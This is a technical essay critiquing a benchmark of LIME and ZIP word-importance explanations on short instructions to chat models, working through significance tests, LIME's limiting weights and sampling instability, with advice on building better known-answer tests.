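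The results for any single model depend on a small number of prompts. If both methods get a prompt right, or both get it wrong, it tells us nothing about which is better. That leaves eight prompts on GPT-4o mini, and ZIP was right on seven of them. If the methods were equally good, each of the eight would be a coin toss, and a split of 7 to 1 or worse would occur about 7 percent of the time. Here is the same calculation for all four models, with ties counted as successes:

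| Model | Only ZIP right | Only LIME right | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Mixtral | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 | 8 | 1 | 0.04 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, ZIP's advantage is significant on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 but not on GPT-4o mini, the model featured in the paper's main comparison. If ties count as failures, the split on Llama 2 is 7 to 1, and the advantage there is no longer significant.

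The evidence is stronger when the four models are combined. Every model received the same 20 prompts, so the 80 attempts are not independent, but we can compare the methods prompt by prompt. ZIP found the target on more models than LIME did for 14 prompts, LIME did so for one, and the two did equally well on the other five. A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. With ties counted as failures, the split is 14 to 2, which is still very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004). So ZIP does find the target word more often on prompts like these, though the size of its advantage on a particular model is uncertain.

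The researchers chose target words whose replacement should change the output. ZIP mostly replaces words, while LIME only deletes them, so this result doesn't show that ZIP is more accurate in general.

There is also some doubt about whether the target word alone decides the output. The researchers say that only a change to that word should affect whether the model gives the right output. They list GPT-4o mini's replies to altered versions of four prompts, and most fit this rule. "Recite the term mirror" still produced "Mirror", and "Repeat the term glass" produced "Glass". But "Display the letter circle" produced "O", even though "circle" was still in the prompt. The category noun, "letter", helped determine that output, so a method that gave it some credit would not be entirely wrong.

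"Can you mention the direction up in our chat?" is a questionable test for a different reason. A full sentence is a natural reply, so a rule that accepts only "up" may reject the reply to the intact prompt. If this happened, deleting or replacing a word could not make the score worse, and the ranking of the words would mean very little. This prompt accounts for three of ZIP's five misses, and LIME also missed the decisive word in it on three models.

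The paper also describes LIME's labels inconsistently. Its account of the set-up defines the second label as any output other than the target word, but a caption to its LIME heatmaps calls it the second most probable alternative output. These definitions can lead to different explanations. Suppose that after a deletion, "Green" has a probability of 0.2, "Hello" has 0.1, and many other replies share the remaining 0.7. Under the first definition, "Green" gets a score of 0.2. If "Hello" is the only alternative and we rescale the two probabilities to add up to 1, "Green" gets 0.67, and the deletion seems far less damaging.

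The tables of top words also leave out the sign and size of the weights. The heatmaps show the sign by color, but only for five of the prompts. For the rest, readers cannot tell whether a word such as "with" supported the target output or worked against it, or whether its weight was slightly or much larger than the target word's. The tables also don't show how often repeated runs of LIME would rank the same word first. At a temperature of 0.5 and with 50 random copies, some of the top words might well change.

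### Building a known-answer test for another model

A test of this kind takes few enough resources that researchers can repeat it on any model they can query, and they can avoid most of these problems.

The target words should be ones that the model is unlikely to produce unless told to. "Hello" is a poor choice, because GPT-4o mini replied "Hello" when "green" was missing from "Say the word green". This did little harm, since LIME found "hello" in seven of its eight attempts on the two prompts that used it. "123" is also risky, because "Print the digits" without "123" produced "1234567890", and a scoring rule that looks for "123" anywhere in the reply would count this as correct. A word like "walnut" avoids both problems.

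A useful test includes several versions of each instruction that differ in only one respect, such as "Say walnut", "Say the word walnut", "Say walnut and then stop" and "Walnut is the word to say". If LIME consistently finds the target in "Say walnut" but not in "Say the word walnut", the added words "the word" are the likely cause. Varying the target's position also prevents a rule that always picks the last word from scoring well.

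Before running LIME, the tester should confirm that the target word decides the output of the model being tested. The tester first decides which replies count as correct, then runs the intact prompt about 20 times and discards it if the model doesn't give the target word nearly every time. The next step is to replace the target with several other words, and then to replace each remaining word with related ones. The output should change along with the target and otherwise stay the same. This check would have caught the problem with "Display the word circle".

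Running every possible deletion for the original 20 prompts would take 1,360 queries, somewhat more than the 1,000 needed for a random sample of 50 copies of each prompt. The nine-word question accounts for 512 of these, so leaving it out would make the complete set smaller than the sample. The fit would still have to weight each deletion by its sampling probability.

The saved queries are better used to run each prompt several times. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) allow for chance differences between replies by comparing the distribution of outputs before and after changing a token. This comparison is simple in a known-answer test, which only requires counting how often the target word comes back. If the intact prompt produces "walnut" in ten runs out of ten and the prompt without "the" does so in nine, the difference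 could easily be chance. If the prompt without "say" produces it in only two, "say" almost certainly matters.

A test should record, for each prompt, whether the target word came first, its rank, the sign of its weight, and the gap between its weight and that of its strongest competitor. A fair way to handle ties is to divide the point equally among the tied words. Under this rule, the original totals would be 72.3 out of 80 for ZIP and 49.5 for LIME. The results should also include scores for rules that pick a random word or the last word, so readers can see what LIME adds.

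Comparing two methods on one model takes more than 20 prompts unless the difference is very large. If the 7-to-1 split on GPT-4o mini had continued over 40 prompts, it would have become 14 to 2, and p would have fallen from 0.07 to 0.004. But the 40 prompts would have to be different instructions, because four versions of the walnut prompt will tend to succeed or fail together and so provide less evidence than four unrelated ones.

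Saving the model's reply after each deletion is also worthwhile, especially when only one word is deleted. If LIME ranks "say" above "walnut", the tester can then check whether the model stopped answering "walnut" when only "say" was missing.

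## Why the command verb and the target word share the credit

For four of the 20 test prompts, *Think or Step-by-Step?* lists some of the replies that GPT-4o mini gave to altered copies. On two of these prompts, "Print the digits 123" and "Repeat the term mirror", LIME had ranked the command verb first. These are the replies that bear on the verb:

| Prompt | Edit | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| the digits 123 | "Print" deleted | One |
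| Display the digits 123 | "Print" replaced | 123 |
| the term mirror | "Repeat" deleted | Reflection |
| Recite the term mirror | "Repeat" replaced | Mirror |
| Print 123 | "the digits" deleted | 123 |

The test assumes that only a change to "123" should affect whether the model outputs "123". Replacing the verb fits this assumption, but deleting it does not. The remaining prompt, "the digits 123", contains no instruction to copy the digits, and the model replied "One".

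The target word still influenced these replies. "Reflection" is related to mirrors, and "word circle" produced "Round". But the test accepts only the exact target word, so "Reflection" and "Hello" both count as failures.

The researchers chose which replies to print and don't report how often the model gave each one. If the printed replies are typical, deleting either the command verb or the target word destroys the output. A method that only deletes words therefore gives no basis for ranking one above the other, even with more altered copies of the prompt.

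### The weights that LIME settles on

Mardaoui and Garreau also worked out the values that LIME's weights approach as the number of copies grows, when the model follows a simple rule. Their Proposition 3 covers rules that give a score of 1 if the copy contains all of certain words, and 0 otherwise. The model would follow such a rule on the prompt "Say the word green" if it replied "Green" exactly when a copy contained both "say" and "green".

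Suppose the rule requires p of the prompt's d words. Let α_p be the average sample weight of LIME's random copies, counting a copy as zero if it has lost any of p chosen words. For a four-word prompt and the default settings, α₀ is 0.376, α₁ is 0.234, α₂ is 0.129 and α₃ is 0.054. α₄ is zero because every random copy lacks at least one word. The LIME weights are then:

required word: [(σ₁ + σ₂ + (p − 1)σ₃)α_p + (d − p)σ₃α_{p+1}] / c

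other word: [(σ₁ + pσ₃)α_p + (σ₂ + (d − p − 1)σ₃)α_{p+1}] / c

The constants σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ and c come from the regression and adjust for how often the copies keep two words together. They depend only on the prompt's length and the bandwidth. For a four-word prompt at the default bandwidth, σ₁ is −0.2338, σ₂ is 0.2035, σ₃ is 0.0576 and c is 0.01526.

Subtracting one formula from the other shows how far a required word leads a word that the rule ignores:

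lead = (σ₂ − σ₃)(α_p − α_{p+1}) / c = (α_p − α_{p+1}) / (α₁ − α₂)

The published paper has a plus sign between σ₂ and σ₃ here, which must be a mistake. The error makes little difference for long documents, but for a four-word prompt with two required words, it would give a lead of 1.29 instead of 0.72.

The proposition is about classifiers, but the formulas need only a score that depends on which words a copy keeps. The probability that a language model gives the target reply is such a score. With unlimited copies and no ridge penalty, a four-word prompt has these weights:

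| Words the rule requires | Weight of each required word | Weight of each other word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.30 | −0.22 |
| 4 | 0 | (none) |

In the last row, every word gets a weight of zero. The model needs all four words, so only the intact prompt produces the output. LIME includes that prompt once and never draws it again, so with unlimited copies it has no effect on the weights. In a real run the weights would be a little above zero, but they would still give no basis for ranking one word above another.

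This short table is enough to work out any other rule for a four-word prompt, because LIME weights are linear in the score: when a score is a sum of simpler scores, so are its weights. Mardaoui and Garreau use this property to explain a small decision tree that gives a restaurant review a score of 1 if it contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". Writing 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the score is

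food + about × everything − food × about × everything

The predicted weights are the sum of the weights for the rule that requires "food" and those for the rule that requires both "about" and "everything", minus the weights for the rule that requires all three words. Without the subtraction, a review with all three words would score 2. The researchers ran LIME 100 times on a review with 35 distinct words, and the weights clustered around the predicted values.

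### The weights for "Say the word green"

The same arithmetic gives the weights for several rules that a model might follow on "Say the word green". The last column gives R², which measures how well the surrogate fits:

| The model replies "Green" if the copy contains | say | the | word | green | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "green" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "say" and "green" | 0.64 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
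| "green" and either "say" or "word" | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| "say", "word" and "green" | 0.30 | −0.22 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

If the model needs only the target word, as the known-answer test assumes, LIME's explanation is perfect.

If the output requires both "say" and "green", LIME gives each word a score of 0.64. Changing the bandwidth cannot break the tie, because both words affect the output in the same way. Other methods would also produce a tie. Deleting one word at a time would give each a score of 1, and Shapley values, which divide credit using a rule from game theory, would give each 0.5.

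A run of 50 copies will rarely give the verb and the target word exactly equal weights. One will get a slightly higher weight by chance, and about half the time it will be the verb. A run of 5,000 copies narrows the gap but doesn't make the target word any more likely to have the higher weight. The only tie in LIME's published results was between a verb and a target word, "repeat" and "mirror", on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

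In the third rule, the noun can replace the verb. A model might well treat both "the word green" and "Say green" as requests to produce that word. The score is the sum of two rules, one that requires "green" and "say" and one that requires "green" and "word", minus the rule that requires all three. For "green" this gives 0.64 + 0.64 − 0.30 = 0.98, and for "say" 0.64 − 0.08 − 0.30 = 0.26. LIME finds the target word easily here because it is the only one of the three without a replacement.

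The negative weights are an artifact of how LIME chooses deletions. When the model needs only "say" and "green", deleting "the" never helps, yet "the" gets a weight of −0.08, as if it worked against the output. Among copies with one word missing, those without "the" still contain "say" and "green", so the model answers "Green". Copies that keep "the" are missing one of the other three words, and in two of those three cases the answer is lost. The absence of "the" is therefore correlated with the model answering "Green", and the surrogate corrects for most of this correlation but not all.

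LIME's version for tables of numbers doesn't have this flaw. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that it gives zero weight, apart from sampling noise, to any feature the model doesn't use. It changes each feature independently of the others, and its sample weights preserve that independence. The text version first chooses how many words to delete, so a copy of the prompt that keeps one word is more likely to have lost another. Mardaoui and Garreau say they could not prove that text LIME gives zero weight to unused words, and their formula shows that it doesn't for four-word prompts.

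An artifact of 0.08 is too small to rank "the" above the required words, which have weights of 0.64. But it makes a small negative weight in a short prompt poor evidence that the word hurt.

### How far the target word leads

Real models are less tidy than these rules. Suppose the model always replies "Green" when it sees both "say" and "green", replies "Green" with probability q when it sees "green" without "say", and never does so without "green". The score is then

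q × green + (1 − q) × say × green

By linearity, "green" gets a weight of q + 0.64(1 − q) and "say" gets 0.64(1 − q), so the target word's weight is higher by q. If q is 0.3, meaning the model still answers "Green" in 30 percent of the copies without a verb, the weights are about 0.75 and 0.45.

The result also follows in a more general form from Mardaoui and Garreau's formula for the weights under any bounded score. The target's weight minus the verb's weight equals the average score of the copies that have the target but not the verb, minus the average score of the copies that have the verb but not the target. Both averages use LIME's sample weights. Copies that have both words or neither cancel out in the subtraction. This holds for any two words, any prompt length and any bandwidth.

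For a four-word prompt, this means that only eight of the 16 possible copies decide which of the two words ranks higher. These are the eight for "Repeat the term mirror", with GPT-4o mini's replies where *Think or Step-by-Step?* lists them:

| Share of the average | "mirror" without "repeat" | Reply | "repeat" without "mirror" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | the term mirror | Reflection | Repeat the term |
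| 20% | the mirror | not listed | Repeat the |
| 20% | term mirror | not listed | Repeat term |
| 8% | mirror | Reflect | Repeat |

The model is very unlikely to answer "Mirror" to any prompt in the last column, so the target's lead depends on the replies in the middle column. Both listed replies are wrong, and together they make up 60 percent of the average. If they are typical, "mirror" can lead "repeat" by at most 0.40, and it has no lead if the model also fails on "the mirror" and "term mirror". For "Print the digits 123", the reply "One" alone limits the lead of "123" over "print" to 0.48.

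The target's lead over the category noun is much safer, at least on GPT-4o mini, which answered "Green" to both "Say the green" and "Say green". These two prompts account for 72 percent of the average in the comparison of "green" and "word", so "green" should lead "word" by at least 0.72. This fits the test results, in which LIME picked a category noun only once on GPT-4o mini. LIME did so more often on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, but the researchers don't list those models' replies to shortened prompts, so we can't tell whether the models needed the noun.

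Under the formula, joint necessity also can't explain why the verb would have a higher weight than the target word. If the model never produces the target word from a prompt that lacks it, the verb's weight can match the target's but can't exceed it in the long run. It can do so only if copies without the target word sometimes score well.

"Print the digits 123" shows how this could happen. The model answered "Print the digits" with "1234567890", which a loose match accepts, and that prompt makes up 52 percent of the average for copies with the verb but not the target. It answered "The digits 123" with "One", so copies with the target but not the verb can score at most 48 percent. If those two replies are stable, "print" outranks "123" however the model answers the other fragments. The scoring rule would be the cause, and requiring an exact match would remove the effect.

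Log-probabilities can also give the command verb more weight than the target word. Suppose the log-probability of "Green" is −6 after "Say the word", since "green" is one of many words the model might output. After "the word green", suppose it is −9, because the model is about to start a paragraph on the color. If the other fragments behave similarly, "say" gets a weight about 3 higher than "green". By this measure, the verb really did more to make that reply likely. An exact-match score would be the same for both fragments, since neither produces "Green".

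### When either of two words is enough

Sometimes either of two words is enough to produce the model's output. For example, a classifier might label the review "A great, wonderful film" as positive if it contains "great" or "wonderful". Deleting just one of these words doesn't change the label, because the other is still there. A method that deletes one word at a time therefore gives all four words a score of zero, although the label depends entirely on two of them.

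LIME does better because some of its copies lack both words. The score is the sum of the two one-word rules minus the rule that requires both, so "great" and "wonderful" each get 1 + 0 − 0.64 = 0.36, and each of the other two words gets 0.08. The ranking is right, but the weights are small for words that completely settle the label. The user can at least tell from the low R² of 0.47 that the fit is poor.

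Redundancy causes more trouble when it affects the target word. People often repeat the important part of an instruction, as in "Say green, only green". If the model needs "say" and at least one "green", and the user has turned off the merging of repeated words, as is usually advisable for prompts, "say" gets 0.98 and each "green" gets 0.26. This is the third rule for "Say the word green" with the roles exchanged, since only the verb has no replacement.

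Even with unlimited copies, the verb would get a much larger weight than the target word. The two weights for "green" add up to only 0.52. The ranking accurately describes the effect of deletions, because the output survives the loss of one "green" but not the loss of "say". But a user who wrote "green" twice for emphasis would be surprised that the repetition made each "green" look less important. For such a prompt, it is better to treat both occurrences as one unit, so that LIME deletes them together.

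### Whether a tie is a mistake

For the decision tree about restaurant reviews, Mardaoui and Garreau write that LIME should ideally give high weights to all three words in the rule and small weights to the rest, and they call it "a satisfying property" that LIME does so. By their standard, weights of 0.64 for both "say" and "green" correctly explain a model that needs both words. In the known-answer test, however, the same weights count as a failure whenever chance puts the verb slightly ahead.

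There is a good argument for the test's standard. Someone who asks why a model replied "Green" usually wants to know why it didn't reply with some other word. "Say" doesn't explain that, since it is also in "Say the word blue", which produced "Blue". A developer who wants a different output needs to change "green", so an explanation that points to "say" misleads them. Substituting a word also keeps the prompt a normal instruction, whereas deleting one can leave "the term mirror", which few people would send to a model.

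But a developer who wants to shorten a prompt needs to know which words can be removed, and only deletion tests that. GPT-4o mini's replies show that "the digits" can be removed but "Print" can't. Substituting "term" for "word" in "Say the term green" produced "Green", which shows that another noun can replace "word", but not that the prompt works without a noun. Substitution can also make a word look necessary when it isn't. "Display the letter circle" produced "O", so the choice of noun matters there, yet "Say the green" worked without a noun.

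Substitution tests also depend heavily on the choice of replacements. The published examples replace verbs with near-synonyms, using "Display" for "Print" and "Recite" for "Repeat". If the tester replaced "Say" with "Define" or "Translate", a chat model would presumably give a definition or a translation, and the verb would look as important as the target word.

A test that replaces words with synonyms will tend to favor "green" over "say", even if the model depends just as much on being told to say the word. Replacing "say" with a synonym leaves the meaning of the instruction much the same. But the instruction quotes "green", so replacing it changes which word the model is told to say. A model told to say the word "emerald" should reply "Emerald", which counts as a changed output.

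The best reason to single out "green" is that the output changes to match its replacement. Changing the verb to "Define" would also change the output, but not to "Define". So the target word supplies the content of the output, while the verb determines what the model does with it. LIME and ZIP can't tell these two roles apart because they record only whether the original output stays the same, not whether a new output matches the replacement.

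### Why the test favors ZIP

ZIP's edits include removing the word, so in principle it should also detect that the model needs the verb. But its score is the percentage of edits that break the output, and removal is only one of many edits. ZIP used about nine edits per word on the seven longer instructions that the researchers studied. If "print" had eight harmless replacements and one harmful deletion, its score would be 11%. If every edit to "123" broke the output, its score would be 100%. Averaging over the edits would therefore rank "123" far above "print", although deletion alone would tie them.

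The verb's deletion may not enter the average, because ZIP discards edited prompts that GPT-4 classifies as ungrammatical or meaningless. For one instruction in the study, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", the filter removed the version without "work". It might well remove "The digits 123" too, since that isn't a complete sentence, whereas "Print the digits" is. ZIP would then test the target word by deletion and replacement, but the verb only by replacement.

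Despite this bias, the test is useful for measuring how well each method finds the word that supplies the output, which many users want to know. But it can't show that LIME is bad at measuring the effect of deletions, because the test counts a verb as a wrong answer even when deleting that verb destroys the output.

A test that suits both methods could count as correct any word that the model demonstrably needs. On GPT-4o mini, credit for "print" and "repeat" would raise LIME's score from 12 to 14 out of 20. The score would reach 16 if LIME's other two verbs, "output" and "say", also proved necessary. ZIP would still score at least 18.

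That leaves four of LIME's picks on GPT-4o mini: "with", "number", "the" and "chat". Joint necessity can't account for "the" in "Enter the word tomato". Even if the model needed "the", that word could only tie with "tomato", unless the model also answered "Tomato" to prompts without "tomato". The model probably didn't need "the", because on the other prompts it gave the right answer without that word whenever the verb and target were present.

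## Broken prompts, few samples and random outputs

LIME ranked "the" first in "Enter the word tomato", "with" first in "Answer with the word pizza", and "chat" first in a question about the direction "up". A model needs both the command verb and the target word, but that can't explain these rankings. They can result from shortened prompts that no longer contain a request, too few shortened copies, or scores that capture very little of each reply. These problems often act together, because broken prompts create ties and random noise then determines which word ranks first.

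### Fragments that are no longer instructions

Deleting "with" from "Answer with the word pizza" leaves "Answer the word pizza", which could be a request to say something about pizza. Deleting "chat" from "Can you mention the direction up in our chat?" leaves an unfinished question. Both prompts still contain the target word, but the model no longer has a clear instruction to output it.

*Think or Step-by-Step?* lists a few of GPT-4o mini's replies to such fragments. The model answered "digits" with "Numbers" and "green" with "Echo", which both look like loose associations. It answered "Display the word" with "Do", which was perhaps a guess at the missing word or the start of a question that a length limit cut off. Every reply on the list is a single word or number. Chat models often answer a bare "green" with a sentence or a question, so the researchers may well have limited the length of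 the replies.

Researchers noticed long before chat models that a model can keep its answer after most of the question is deleted. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) started with questions that a model answered correctly and repeatedly deleted the least important word for as long as the answer stayed the same. One model answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about Nikola Tesla with a confidence of 0.78. When only the word "did" remained, it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. The shortened questions averaged 2.3 words. People who tried to answer them scored 32 out of 100, compared with 81 on the full questions.

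The older models had to pick a passage from the paragraph whatever the question looked like, so they gave the same answer even when the question was cut to fragments. This made informative words look unimportant. A chat model can give other kinds of reply, which can cause the opposite error. If removing a minor word breaks an instruction, the model may not answer at all, and the word then looks necessary.

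It is debatable whether that counts as an error of LIME. In another of Feng and colleagues' examples, a paragraph described where two football teams practiced, and the model's confidence stayed high when "Broncos", the name of the team in question, was removed from the question. A method that deletes one word at a time will therefore not highlight "Broncos". Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model, because it did ignore the word. By the same reasoning, if a chat model stops answering "Pizza" when "with" is missing, a high weight for "with" correctly describes the model's strange behavior.

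Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to explanations that rely on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data the model learned from. They argue that the model never learned how to respond to such inputs, so its response depends partly on accidents such as the random starting values of its parameters. People expect an explanation to show what the model learned from data, but these explanations partly reflect those accidents. Earlier researchers had worried that nobody can tell whether a drop in confidence on such an input comes from the missing information or from the strangeness of the text. Hase and colleagues reply that for a single trained model there is no such ambiguity, because someone changed the input and the output changed.

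One remedy is to add randomly shortened texts to the training data. Classifiers based on BERT, a language model from 2018, lost only 0.7 points of accuracy on average after this training, and they became up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words. Without the extra training, cutting words out of film reviews lowered one classifier's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than leaving them in place and blocking the model's attention to them. Someone who can reach a chat model only through a company's interface can neither retrain it this way nor block its attention to chosen words.

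The objection also applies less well to chat models. Their training data contains many typing errors and clipped search queries, so "Say word green" is hardly unusual input. For short instructions, ambiguity is probably the bigger problem. "The word tomato" is an ordinary English phrase, but it contains no instruction.

Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) ran into this in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* when they asked ChatGPT to rate film reviews with words missing. The model sometimes refused, so they told it to do its best whether or not the sentence made sense. This was a reasonable fix because they removed words only from the review, not from the instruction. For "Say the word green", a similar message could ask the model to guess what an incomplete instruction means. But Huang and colleagues point out that changing the prompt in effect changes the model. The explanation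 would then describe how the model behaves with the extra message.

In the worst case, every deletion breaks the output. With 50 copies of a four-word prompt in the expected proportions, each word gets a weight of about 0.10, instead of the zero it would get with unlimited copies. In a real run the proportions are uneven, so the word that ranks first is determined by chance, and "the" is as likely to rank first as "tomato".

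This failure is easy to recognize from the run's full output. All the weights are small and close together, R² is about 0.2, and the surrogate predicts a score of about 0.2 for the intact prompt, whose true score is 1. The same failure could also explain why LIME picked "the" for the tomato prompt on both OpenAI models. If both models failed on every fragment, their scores would be identical, and a shared random seed would produce identical weights. This is a guess, because the published tables don't include the weights for this prompt or the replies to its fragments.

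### What fifty copies can and cannot separate

Fifty perturbed copies of the prompt are enough to separate words that have very different effects on the model's output. Suppose the model answers "Green" exactly when the prompt contains both "say" and "green". With many copies, LIME's weight for "green" exceeds its weight for "the" by 0.72. With 50 copies, the standard error of that difference is about 0.1, so "the" has practically no chance of ranking first. A small sample can therefore put "the" on top only if something else, such as broken fragments, has already brought the weights close together.

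Close races are another matter. Let q again be the probability that the model answers "Green" when "green" is present and "say" is missing, which is also the target word's long-run lead over the verb. A normal approximation gives these chances that "say" will nevertheless outrank "green":

| Copies | q = 0 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 22% | 4% |
| 200 | 50% | 6% | 0.03% |
| 500 | 50% | 0.7% | below 0.01% |

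The errors come from an uneven draw of masks and from the randomness of the replies. Running all 16 masks three times takes 48 queries and removes the unevenness. The word "say" can then never outrank "green" under this rule, because prompts without "green" never succeed. The two words still tie if none of the 12 replies to prompts with "green" but without "say" is "Green", which happens 28 percent of the time when q is 0.1. Using the same 48 queries on only the eight prompts that contain exactly one of the two words lowers the chance of a tie to 8 percent.

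The ridge penalty does not cause these errors. With 50 copies in the expected proportions, it shrinks the gap between any two words' weights by about 16 percent on a four-word prompt and 18 percent on a nine-word prompt. Because it shrinks real and accidental gaps alike, it has little effect on which word ranks first. It matters more when someone treats every word above a fixed weight as important.

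The penalty distorts explanations much more in LIME's version for images. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) shows that with the default kernel width of 0.25, an image with one segment missing gets a sample weight of about one ten-millionth. A four-word prompt with one word missing gets 0.87. The image weights are so small that the penalty overwhelms the data and the explanation shrinks towards zero. The paper also compares the top 20 segments from runs with different random seeds. Even with more than 2,000 copies, only about 40 percent of the distinct segments across two runs' lists appeared on both.

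GLIME, a replacement for LIME, draws each copy with a probability proportional to the weight LIME would have given it, then counts all copies equally. It approaches the same explanation as LIME but wastes fewer queries. For "Say the word green", about 28 of 50 copies would have one word missing and almost none would be blank. By the same approximation as in the table, the verb's chance of outranking the target at q = 0.1 would fall from 22 to about 16 percent. The gain is modest because LIME's default weights for text are not extreme.

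Some of GLIME's reported stability may also arise because its samples barely differ. Under the published formula, each segment stays in the image with a probability of about 0.9999999 at a kernel width of 0.25. A few hundred copies would nearly all be intact, and a surrogate fitted to identical copies can return the same ranking every time without having learned anything. Consistent with this, the overlap between runs with 128 copies was 0.95 at a width of 0.25 and 0.60 at a width of 0.5, where deletions are more frequent.

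LIME is known to be unstable, but *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that it remains popular. On long texts, even thousands of copies may not be enough. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) explained the same texts repeatedly, varying only the number of copies, from 1,000 to 7,000. They compared each explanation with the one from LIME's default of 5,000 copies. The average similarity was 82 and 84 percent on two datasets and 71.5 percent on IMDb film reviews. On the film reviews, when LIME used fewer than about 4,000 copies, small changes in the number still made a large difference to the explanation.

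Burger and colleagues observed more instability on longer documents, but did not find out what causes it. A film review allows far more combinations of deletions than anyone could run, while a four-word prompt allows 15. Their figures therefore apply better to a system prompt of several paragraphs than to "Say the word green".

*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) sets the number of copies based on the data. It adds features to the surrogate one at a time. Before each addition, it tests whether the best candidate would probably beat the runner-up again with a new set of copies. If the test fails, it estimates how many copies it needs, draws them and starts again.

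For the weights of "say" and "green", the same criterion at the 5 percent level would typically require about 450 copies when q is 0.1 and about 90 when q is 0.3. When q is zero, the two words are equally important and no number of copies is enough. Zhou and colleagues suggest an upper limit for such cases. A user who reaches the limit should report a tie.

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends a simpler fix, which is to set a fixed random seed or use a deterministic sampling method. A fixed seed makes a result reproducible, but if the sample is unlucky, every run repeats it and the user may never notice. Running every mask is also deterministic, and it avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on a random sample.

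### What a single reply leaves out

If a model answers "the word green" with "Green" 10 percent of the time, a single exact-match score will usually be 0, which hides the small difference that should rank "green" above "say".

Lowering the temperature makes the replies more consistent, but it can hide this difference. For a one-token reply, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If "Green" has a probability of 0.3 and a single alternative has 0.7, "Green" will appear in about 16 percent of the replies. At a temperature of 0, it will never appear. If the other fragments behave similarly, the only replies that raised the weight of "green" above that of "say" disappear. Running every mask then gives the two words exactly equal weights, and with randomly drawn masks, which word ranks first is a matter of chance.

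One way to get a finer score from text is to ask the model how confident it is. Huang and colleagues did this with ChatGPT, which did not reveal its probabilities at the time. They had it rate 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with a confidence between 0 and 1. The confidence scores were mostly round numbers, and deleting a single word often left them unchanged. This happened for 82.6 percent of the words when the model had to explain its rating before giving it, and for 54.5 percent when it gave the rating first.

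In one example, the model's confidence was 0.90 for "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever". It stayed at 0.90 without "ever", dropped to 0.80 without "greatest", and remained at 0.80 until little more than "of the movies" was left. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model fills in missing words as it would correct a typing error, and that it has learned to imitate people, who don't change their opinion of a review because one word is missing.

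Because so many words have no measurable effect on their own, methods that delete one word at a time leave many words tied. LIME does somewhat better because it also deletes several words together. In the rating-first version, removing LIME's top words lowered the stated confidence by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.20 for the words that single deletions ranked highest. LIME needed an average of 183 queries and about 20 minutes per sentence.

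The model's stated confidence would not be a good score for "Say the word green". Asking for it adds another instruction to the prompt, and the number the model writes may differ from its probability of answering "Green". Repeating the original query and counting how often the model answers "Green" is slower, but it estimates that probability directly.

### Whether better models help

*The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2024) tested the expectation that a more capable model relies on more sensible words and so receives more sensible explanations. The study used DeBERTaV3, a language model for classifying text, in four sizes from 22 to 304 million parameters. These models output probabilities, so random replies could not affect the results. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and another was to answer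 commonsense questions with five options.

The researchers computed LIME explanations for 100 examples of each task. They measured plausibility as the overlap between LIME's top words and the words that people had marked, divided by all the words on either list. They measured faithfulness by how far the model's probability fell after they removed LIME's top words:

| Task | Measure | Smallest model | Largest model |
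|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | Accuracy | 92.0% | 93.2% |
| Sentence pairs | Overlap with people | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Sentence pairs | Fall in probability | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Commonsense questions | Accuracy | 33.1% | 37.8% |
| Commonsense questions | Overlap with people | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Commonsense questions | Fall in probability | 0.30 | 0.39 |

Larger models were more accurate, but LIME's explanations of them did not overlap more with the words people chose. Heyen and colleagues take this as a sign that LIME's explanations do not match what the models do internally. This result alone can't establish that, since a better model may rely on different words from the ones people mark.

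Their measure of faithfulness improved with model size, which suggests the opposite conclusion, but it is also open to doubt. It removes words, as LIME does, so LIME scores higher for finding words whose absence breaks the text. Scores were also low for sentence pairs in which neither sentence supports or contradicts the other. Heyen and colleagues suspect that such a pair often stays neutral however many words are removed.

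The four models differed in accuracy by only a few points, and all of them are tiny by current standards. None had the training on human feedback that turns a language model into a chat assistant. Even so, the study gives no evidence that LIME's choices will come to match a human reader's just because the models improve.

### Finding the cause of a surprising top word

When LIME ranks "the" highest, the first step is to read the shortened prompts and their replies, starting with the prompts that lack only one word. For a four-word prompt, these carry more than half of the total sample weight. A question or a refusal in reply to "Enter word tomato" indicates a broken instruction. A reply such as "Tomato! Is there anything else?" indicates that the scoring rule is too strict. The reply to the intact prompt should also be checked, because the ranking is meaningless if that reply fails.

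If the prompt is short, the next step is to run every mask. Hase and colleagues found exhaustive search practical for texts of up to about ten tokens, and a ten-word prompt has 1,024 possible masks. If "the" no longer ranks first once every mask is included with the proper weights, its earlier lead came from an unlucky sample.

If "the" still ranks highest, chance variation in the replies may be the reason. The most useful prompts to repeat are those that contain either "the" or the target word but not both, since only these affect which of the two ranks higher. Ten runs of each are a reasonable start, but too few to separate two words with similar scores. Three successes in ten against none in ten could easily be chance (p = 0.21).

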